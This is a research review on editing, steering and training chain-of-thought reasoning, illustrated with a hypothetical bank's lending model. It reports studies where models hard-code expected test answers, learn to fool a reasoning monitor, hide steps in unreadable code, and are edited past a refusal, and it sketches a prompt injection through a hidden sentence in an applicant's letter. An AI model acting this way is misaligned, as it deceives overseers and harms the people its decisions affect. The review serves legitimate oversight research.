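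Position clearly matters, since replacing 4% of tokens in the right places helped more than replacing 25% at random. But the random comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two models agree at most positions and a random replacement will usually be the word the small model would have written anyway. Shen and colleagues found marked disagreement at about 8% of tokens, so replacing a quarter of all tokens at random would correct only about a quarter of those, or 2% of the text. The experiment shows that a correction has to come where the small model would otherwise go wrong, but it is weaker evidence that a few of those places matter far more than the others.

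Correcting 4% of tokens also takes many more interventions than changing one or two decisive steps. In a 2,000-token solution, it would mean 80 separate corrections, each chosen in light of everything written so far. This may be why the method succeeds where Li and Goyal's openings mostly failed, since their guide gave advice only once, while this helper made corrections throughout the solution. The problems also differed, because Li and Goyal chose only ones that a model could hardly ever solve.

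Supervising a model this way still takes a lot of computation, because the helper has to evaluate every token to find the disagreements. Shen and colleagues report that intervening where the small model is uncertain works nearly as well and avoids this extra computation. They also got similar results with a pair of Llama models, but had to replace about 20% of the tokens. To use the method, the bank would need a helper that already makes better lending decisions.

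### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied a similar problem inside networks. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they asked whether the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. They used GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts it knew, such as the country a university is in.

They used causal tracing to locate a fact. They added noise to the name of the university so that the model could no longer complete the sentence correctly. Then they restored the original activations in a few layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Layers that restored a lot of it presumably carried the fact. Separately, they edited the weights in different layers to make the model give a false answer, and measured how well each edit worked.

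The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. In the layer that people usually edited, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13.

The edits in that test scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using other editing methods. In these tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, about 59% on average, but tracing still explained at most a further 3.2%. Even in the test designed to resemble causal tracing most closely, tracing results were only weakly related to editing success.

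Many layers may store the same fact, and an edit to one layer may override what the others contribute. Someone editing the model needs to know which layers they can change to get a different answer, but tracing shows which layers carry the fact before the edit.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a more extreme case. They edited 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model to try to make it more truthful. With a simple edit, heads that a probe had linked to truthfulness worked much better than random ones. But when they optimized the edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well, and about as well as retraining much more of the model. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each sufficient, none of which had stood out in the probe.

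A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour originates at the edited place, since it may only show that the edit was strong enough. Conversely, Li and colleagues could detect the influence of a professor's endorsement but found no compact place to intervene on it.

*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) offers a practical alternative to this by trying a weak edit and measuring its effect. The weak edit's effect predicted the results of stronger edits, including their side effects, much better than information about where the model represented something. The bank could similarly test a proposed correction on a few dozen applications before relying on a map of influential sentences.

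### Steering at the moment of decision

In some tasks, the model makes a decision at a known point, and intervening there can be very effective. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studies small agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, an agent might ask which draft to ship when the user has said "ship the draft addressed to Sam" and there is only one such draft. The agents answer in one line without a chain of thought, so they decide at the token just before the reply.

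The researchers found an internal direction that separated asking from acting, and moved the activations along it at that token. In five model families, a strong push turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions. A milder push turned 12% to 20% of them into actions in four of the families and 75% in the fifth. The researchers tested random directions only with the milder push, and these changed at most one case in 74. Only these five of the 13 candidate families suited the experiment.

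The agents usually represented the request as clear. In four families, a probe could detect this in the activations even when the agent went on to ask for clarification. But in the two families where the researchers tried changing that representation, the decision whether to ask hardly ever changed. Someone who found the representation first might reasonably try to correct it, even though it was already accurate.

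Zavattari and colleagues then steered one model, Qwen2.5-3B, only when its activations indicated both that the request was clear and that the model was about to ask a question. In three tests of 200 requests, total failures fell from 86–95 to 16–24, and the model still asked nearly all of its necessary questions. An instruction not to ask unnecessary questions made results worse in all three tests.

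Making the change permanent was less predictable. The researchers trained small additions to the weights, either in the layers around the decision or in all the layers. Qwen passed every test in three runs after the localized training, but training all the layers made it drop too many necessary questions. In three other model families, the localized training failed and training all the layers usually worked. In the fifth family, the localized result varied between runs. The researchers wrote down two successive rules to predict which approach would work for a new model, and both failed.

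### Why the step that matters may be the wrong one to edit

The success of an edit depends on the step's influence, what replaces the step, and whether the replacement lasts. The expected effect is roughly the chance that the edit lasts multiplied by the change it causes if it does.

Suppose the bank's model writes that the applicant defaulted last year, which raises the chance of refusal by 45 percentage points. A reviewer who thinks old defaults should count for less replaces the sentence with "The applicant has no defaults." The application still shows the default, so the model restores the original remark nine times out of ten, and the edit lowers the chance of refusal by about 4.5 points on average. If the reviewer instead adds "Defaults that the applicant has since repaid should count for little" near the end, this might lower the chance of refusal by only 15 points when the model follows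 it. But if the model follows it 80% of the time, the average effect is 12 points.

Editing at the less influential position is better here because the new sentence fits the evidence and the model has fewer chances left to undo it. In other cases an early edit will be better because it changes what the model looks for. An edit at either position can fail if the model has a second sufficient reason for the same conclusion, such as the forged payslip.

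Decisive steps still help a reviewer write a more relevant correction, because they show what the model's decision currently depends on. The bank would then have to test the correction, including on applications where the original decision was right.

### Corrections, mistakes and attacks

If a reviewer can correct the outcome by editing one step, a mistaken or malicious sentence at that step can also change it. This matters most for agents, whose reasoning may be mixed with search results, documents and the output of other programs. An applicant could upload a letter with a hidden sentence saying that the bank has already verified their income. If the model repeats that claim at the decisive step, the notes will contain a clear reason for a bad decision.

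Suppose the model follows a sentence inserted at its decisive step 80% of the time, whoever wrote it. If, in every 1,000 decisions, reviewers try to correct 30 bad ones and attackers try to corrupt five good ones, the bank gains 24 good decisions and loses four. If attackers target 50, it still gains 24 but loses 40. Making the model ignore inserted text would reduce both the gains and the losses.

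An ideal model would accept good corrections and reject bad ones. Li and Goyal's two tests suggest that current models often do neither, since distractions derailed them about a quarter of the time in mathematics and correct guidance rarely helped. Repeated edits can also overcome a refusal. In the experiments with fixed steering sentences, DeepSeek-R1 still refused to advise on insurance fraud after the researchers replaced one statement of refusal, but complied after they replaced two.

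The bank can't rely on the model to notice such changes, given how poorly the models did in Napa and colleagues' tests. The bank would have to control who can write into the reasoning, keep outside documents separate from its own corrections, and record every edit so a second reviewer can check it.

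## Training models toward concentrated, readable reasoning

A reviewer who corrects the bank's model by editing its notes has to do so for every application. The bank could instead train the model to reason in a way that is easier to check. It might want the notes to control the decision, every remark in them to affect it, or one or two clear sentences to settle it. Training can achieve one of these goals and miss the others. If twenty remarks each add two percentage points to the chance of refusal, the notes control the decision and every remark affects it, but no single remark is decisive.

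Existing methods can make answers depend on the written reasoning and remove redundant steps, but no known method trains a model to place most of the influence on its answer in a few readable steps. Basu and Chakraborty's method comes closest, rewarding a model when individual steps affect its answer. But this reward favours chains in which every step matters. If necessity is the share of steps that affect the answer, a chain of twenty essential steps would have a necessity of 100%, while a chain with one decisive step and nineteen that don't affect the answer would have a necessity of 5%.

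### Making the answer go through the text

Jia and colleagues train for all three of their conditions for faithfulness. They call these sufficiency (the chain largely determines the answer), completeness (the prompt adds almost nothing to it) and necessity (changing the chain changes the answer). To measure sufficiency, they give the chain to a separate model and see how uncertain it is about the answer. For the other two, they calculate how strongly a tiny change to each token's representation would affect the answer. If $g_t$ is that sensitivity for token $t$, then

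$$\text{direct dependence}=\frac{\sum_{t\in P}g_t}{\sum_t g_t},\qquad \text{necessity}=\frac{\sum_{t\in C}g_t}{\sum_t g_t},$$

where $P$ is the prompt, $C$ is the chain, and the lower sums cover all the tokens, including the answer's.

In their version of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, an automatic check scores them, and a weight update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Their four methods change only the update.

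| Method | What changes during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer can't attend to the prompt, so it has to draw on the chain. |
| Gradient mask | The answer attends to the prompt as usual, but the update doesn't reinforce those links. |
| CoT gradient | Only the chain's tokens contribute directly to the change in the weights. |
| FACT | A small distortion of the prompt's representation, chosen to do the most harm, teaches the model to rely on it less. |

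Even with both masks, a model's activations at the chain's tokens can carry information about the prompt that the chain's text doesn't state, and the answer can still attend to those activations. The sensitivity measure should detect this, since it includes the prompt's effect on the answer by any route.

Jia and colleagues first trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on arithmetic problems that came with a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. With each of the four methods, the model mentioned the guess in its chain of thought much more often. The model trained with CoT gradient also got substantially more answers right when the guess was wrong. Overall accuracy was near 75% for ordinary training and most of the methods, which is what a model would score by always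 repeating the guess.

Counting mentions of the guessed number is a weak measure, because a chain that works out the answer without relying on the professor's guess will still contain that number whenever the guess is right. A better test changed the number in either the prompt or the chain and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT gradient and the two masks, changing the chain had an effect about as large as changing the prompt, or larger.

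In the next task, models had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. With every training method, a 4-billion-parameter model soon passed nearly all of these tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, because it increasingly wrote a table of the expected answers instead of a working program. Models trained in the ordinary way or with the gradient mask almost never showed this table in their reasoning. It appeared there far more often with the other three methods, most reliably with CoT gradient. A 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

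In the published examples of this disclosure, the reasoning contains complaints about unusual inputs and then presents the table as a corrected version of the program. A monitor could catch this in the reasoning, but it could also catch it in the final program. A draft of the answer can meet all three conditions for faithfulness without giving any reason for the answer. If the bank's model drafted its refusal letter in its notes and then copied it out, the notes would completely determine the letter, but the refusal could still be based on the postcode.

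The last test is more convincing because the training contained no hints. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. Models trained with CoT gradient were as accurate without hints as models trained in the ordinary way, and they followed wrong hints about as often. As ordinary training went on, the model acknowledged the hints it followed less and less in its chain of thought. With CoT gradient, explicit acknowledgements held steady. The method therefore made the hints' influence easier to see with no apparent loss of accuracy, but it didn't make the model less likely to follow them. The two masks required too much computation to run at this scale.

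None of these experiments measured how much each sentence in a chain of thought influenced the answer. The chain as a whole could have a larger effect because of one decisive step or many small ones.

### Rewarding chains that reveal what the model will do

Anwar and colleagues change the reward instead of the update. The model writes 16 chains and outputs for each prompt, and each chain earns more if it makes its own output easier to predict. For output $o_i$, chain $z_i$ and prompt $x$, the score is

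$$\hat I_i=\log\pi(o_i\mid z_i,x)-\log\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i\mid z_k,x),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's own probability. Suppose the bank's model refuses with probability 0.8 after one set of notes and 0.4 on average over all 16 sets. That set scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. If every set of notes made refusal equally likely, each would score zero, however clear it was. The reward therefore does most for decisions that vary from run to run.

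In 2025, Baker and colleagues reported that training a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal its intentions. Anwar and colleagues' models concealed their cheating even without such training, and rewarding them for passing the monitor made the concealment worse. On simple Python tasks, a model rewarded for looking innocent cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating.

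Adding the score for predictability largely prevented this. The model gave up cheating on the Python tasks, never started on the mathematics problems, and cheated less on translating theorems into Lean. On the first two tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when the researchers rewarded correct monitoring directly, which requires knowing which outputs are cheating. An AI judge also rated how much of the necessary reasoning the final chains contained, from 0 to 4:

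| Reward | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and fooling the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Both, plus predictability | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Such ratings can mislead. In the middle row, the model's chains on Python and mathematics looked more complete after it had learned to deceive the monitor.

Strengthening the reward shortened the reasoning chains on the Python tasks, which Anwar and colleagues attribute to the model keeping only the most informative parts. A stronger reward may therefore concentrate reasoning, but the strongest settings led a 3-billion-parameter model to write very simple chains and broken outputs. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with the reward also solved fewer mathematics problems than it did when rewarded only for correct answers.

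Reasoning can score well on predictability and still be hard for others to read, because the score uses the model's own probabilities. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. They added the predictability score in five runs. One model gave up deceiving the monitor and wrote out its working. Three left out steps or wrote mistakes that they then ignored. The last wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow. It had by far the highest predictability score, although it mostly failed to solve the equations. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the score with a different model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, so that the model isn't rewarded for writing in a private code.

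Fu and colleagues train more directly for disclosure. They built pairs of prompts, one of which contains an extra influence, such as a suggested answer, a new piece of evidence or an incentive to deceive. They then tried three methods:

- **Learning from guided examples.** A copy of the model receives private instructions to explain how the influence affected it. The model then learns to write similar chains without the instructions.
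- **Reinforcement learning.** The model earns 4 points if its output shows the expected influence and its chain admits it, loses 2 if only one of these is true, and gets 0 if neither is.
- **Guided scoring.** The model writes its own chains, and a copy with private instructions scores them token by token.

The tests covered 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, using three models and three monitors. The main score, a variant of g-mean², rose in all 27. The largest gain came from reinforcement learning on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, whose score rose from 46 to 76 out of 100 with one monitor. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by less than 6 points in every case.

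The main score can overstate how much a monitor catches. When the postcode causes at least three quarters of the bank's refusals and a monitor flags 60% of all refusals, the flags might all fall on refusals that the postcode caused. The monitor would then have caught at most 0.60/0.75, or 80%, of those. But if it also flagged every refusal that would have happened anyway, it might have caught as little as (0.60 + 0.75 − 1)/0.75, or 47%. The scores still rose in 26 of the 27 combinations under this pessimistic assumption, so the improvement doesn't depend on the favourable one.

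The reinforcement learning reward gives 4 points to a model that deceives and admits it in its chain, but nothing to a model that ignores the incentive and stays honest. This could teach a model to give in to bad influences more often, as long as it says so. Fu and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models could still hide an influence when told to, and they note that better detection doesn't establish that the chains are more faithful.

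One of their examples comes close to a readable decisive step. The 9-billion-parameter model had to market a privacy app that secretly collects data, under pressure to win downloads. Before training, it wrote in its reasoning that it must refuse to deceive anyone, and then it advertised privacy anyway. After training, it wrote that it would advertise privacy because it had been instructed to maximize downloads. All three monitors caught this every time. But nobody removed the new sentence to see whether the decision depended on it.

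### Removing steps that do little

Rewards for correct answers leave redundancy in place because they don't penalize an extra check. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove the redundant steps from finished chains and train models on what remains. They start with a chain that gives the right answer. For each step, they have a model write something different and continue from there $k$ times, and a checking model decides whether each new chain is sound. If $V_i$ is 1 for a sound continuation and 0 otherwise, the step's probability of being necessary and sufficient is about

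$$1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}V_i.$$

If three of ten continuations without the step succeed, the step scores 0.7. The procedure keeps the step if its score is above a threshold and otherwise drops it. This scoring is close to measuring influence by resampling, so the procedure is the most direct attempt so far to select steps by influence.

Pruning raises the average score per step without concentrating influence in fewer steps. If ten steps had equal influence before pruning, they still do afterward, so the reader has a shorter chain to read but still has to check the same ten steps.

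Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 1,229 pruned chains, and separately on the same chains before pruning. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on full chains | Trained on pruned chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 76.4%, 77 steps | 81.6%, 55 steps | 78.2%, 33 steps |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 84.6%, 77 steps | 82.8%, 52 steps | 91.7%, 36 steps |
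| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 85.8%, 62 steps | 59.8%, 66 steps | 86.7%, 29 steps |

Pruning roughly halved the number of steps without lowering accuracy below its starting level. For the DeepSeek model, though, accuracy was higher with the full chains than with the pruned ones. Yu and colleagues warn that pruning may reduce performance on very complex tasks.

Other methods reward brevity during reinforcement learning. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, use the entropy of the model's next-word predictions, which is high when many words seem possible. They found that in correct solutions entropy tends to fall faster and end lower. Their reward divides a chain into $T$ chunks and replaces the entropy $H_t$ of each chunk with the highest entropy from there to the end:

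$$R=1-\frac{1}{T\ln 20}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(H_t,\dots,H_T).$$

The method multiplies this reward by a bonus for being shorter than the model's other attempts, and gives nothing for wrong answers. A chain with entropies of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 has a reward of 0.87 before the bonus. The same values in the order 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.73, because the late uncertainty counts against every earlier chunk. The method therefore encourages a model to settle early and not reopen questions near the end.

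A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained this way used 47% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 58% to 72%. Part of such gains comes from finishing within the length limit. Almost all the problems that a smaller model newly solved were ones where it had previously reached that limit before answering.

Entropy is a weak indicator of which step decides the answer. Wei and colleagues did no better than chance when they used the fall in entropy at a single step to distinguish correct steps from the first wrong one. They could see the difference only over whole chains.

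*Step-GRPO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts reasoning steps by words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Its training procedure stops the model at each of these words and makes it answer. If the model is confident enough, the reasoning ends there. A correct response also gets a smaller reward if it contains more of these words than the model's other correct attempts. With twice the average number of steps, it loses about 38% of its reward for accuracy.

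Scalena and colleagues located the commitment boundary the same way, by stopping the model to test its answer, so this training should teach a model to stop soon after it has settled on one. Qwen3-8B used 32% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.1%. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 62.1% to 56.1%, but it fell further, to 54.6%, with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the penalty on steps probably wasn't the cause.

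### Shorter reasoning that nobody can read

None of these three studies tested whether a monitor did better with the shorter chains. Shortening can help a reader if it removes repetition, but a model can also shorten its chain by doing more of the reasoning without writing it down. In the experiment with simple equations, one model was rewarded for misleading the monitor and was not scored on predictability. It cut its chains from about 150 tokens to about 100 by leaving out steps and doing them internally, and it still solved almost 60% of the equations.

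Latent reasoning is the extreme case. The model feeds a set of internal numbers back into itself where it would otherwise write a word, so it can continue a long computation without producing text. Suppose the bank's model replaced nineteen of its twenty sentences with such numbers and then wrote "The applicant defaulted last year, so refuse." The visible notes would score perfectly on every index of concentration because one step would have all the measurable influence, but the reviewer couldn't read most of the reasoning.

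Developers can't use the number of visible steps as a target for readability, because that number falls whether the model cuts repetition or the reasons for its answer.

### What concentration might cost

Uneven reasoning doesn't seem less accurate, at least in mathematics. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) started from a theory that people communicate best when they spread information evenly. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write several solutions to each problem and picked one based on how much its entropy varied between steps.

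| Solution chosen | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all solutions | 67.3% | 43.3% | 32.6% |
| Most uneven entropy | 72.2% | 45.6% | 34.2% |
| Most even entropy | 64.4% | 43.3% | 32.2% |
| Lowest entropy | 63.3% | 37.8% | 33.1% |

The most uneven solutions were right more often than average on all three sets. The gains are small, amounting to only one or two of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. These solutions were also picked after they were written, which doesn't show that training a model to write uneven solutions would help, and uneven uncertainty isn't the same as concentrated influence. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured influence and found that more accurate combinations of model and benchmark had more concentrated chains. That is also only a correlation, but neither study suggests that concentration itself lowers accuracy.

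Rewarding confidence may be risky, because the solutions with the lowest entropy did worse than average on AIME 2025. Wei and colleagues avoid part of this problem by rewarding low entropy only when the answer is correct, but for most of its decisions the bank has no correct answer to check against.

Removing redundant steps could also make a model worse at correcting its errors. Suppose a model gets a calculation wrong 10% of the time. If it does the calculation three times independently and takes the majority answer, it is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Removing the two repeats would more than triple the error rate, even though they look unnecessary whenever the first calculation is right. In practice, repeats often share the same mistake, so the loss would be smaller.

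The training results are consistent with lower accuracy in weaker models. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 63.2% accuracy with Chen and colleagues' method, 60.7% with a simple length penalty, and 66.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method did not reduce the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model. When Wei and colleagues applied extreme pressure for brevity, accuracy on their validation problems dropped from nearly 60% to about 37%.

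These benchmarks mostly measure errors that the models make on their own. A better test would plant an error in a shortened chain and see whether the model recovers. Penalizing "Wait" could be especially harmful when an error has been planted, since von Recum and colleagues found that models express much more doubt just after a disturbance. A model that has learned to avoid such words might follow a false sentence in an applicant's letter that it would otherwise have questioned.

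Making answers depend more on individual steps may have a similar drawback. Basu and Chakraborty report that the models whose answers changed most when the researchers removed a step were also more sycophantic, or more inclined to adopt a user's opinion. A model that is influenced more by its own reasoning text might also be influenced more by a misleading suggestion. But the researchers compared models from different companies, so other differences in training could explain the link.

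### Rewarding the look of a decision

If the bank rewarded notes that appear decisive, its model could keep weighing twenty small remarks and then add "The deciding factor is last year's default." An AI judge might well give these notes a high grade. The added sentence could be false, and it would distract the reviewer from the remarks that produced the decision.

Nobody has trained a model on such a reward, but a prompting experiment suggests that a model can write much more about why its steps matter without relying on them much more. Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each of its steps was necessary when judging film reviews. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 with the standard prompt to 17.6, but the share of step removals that changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

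Describing the reward in a model's prompt can also change its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on science questions with only their predictability score as a reward. With a standard prompt, 3.8% of its chains of thought contained the final answer at least twice. When the prompt explained that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share rose to 55.1%. Only about 1% of chains contained explicit attempts to exploit the score, and the repetition had little effect on the score itself. But a reward based on a judge's impression of decisiveness might well reinforce this kind of repetition.

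Chen and colleagues' definition counts steps by words such as "Wait", so a model can also reduce its number of steps by dropping the word and keeping the check that followed it. Its reasoning would look more confident without having changed.

Rewarding concentrated influence, as measured by resampling, would be harder to exploit, but it could favour arbitrary decisions over consistent ones. Resampling gives a low score to any sentence that the model would almost always have written, such as a remark about a default that it never overlooks. If the model instead chose at random between "I lean toward refusing" and "I lean toward approving" and then followed its choice, the sentence stating that choice would have nearly all the measured influence.

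A developer might do better to show a second model only the two or three most influential sentences, and reward the first model when the second correctly predicts what it would do if the application changed. A stated reason might help the second model predict whether a different postcode would change the decision, but a bare verdict wouldn't. Jia and colleagues report that Hase and Potts already reward whole chains of reasoning for helping a second model make such predictions. Showing the second model only a few sentences would also push the first to concentrate its reasoning. The developer would still have to test separately whether the decisions depend on those sentences, by deleting or replacing them.
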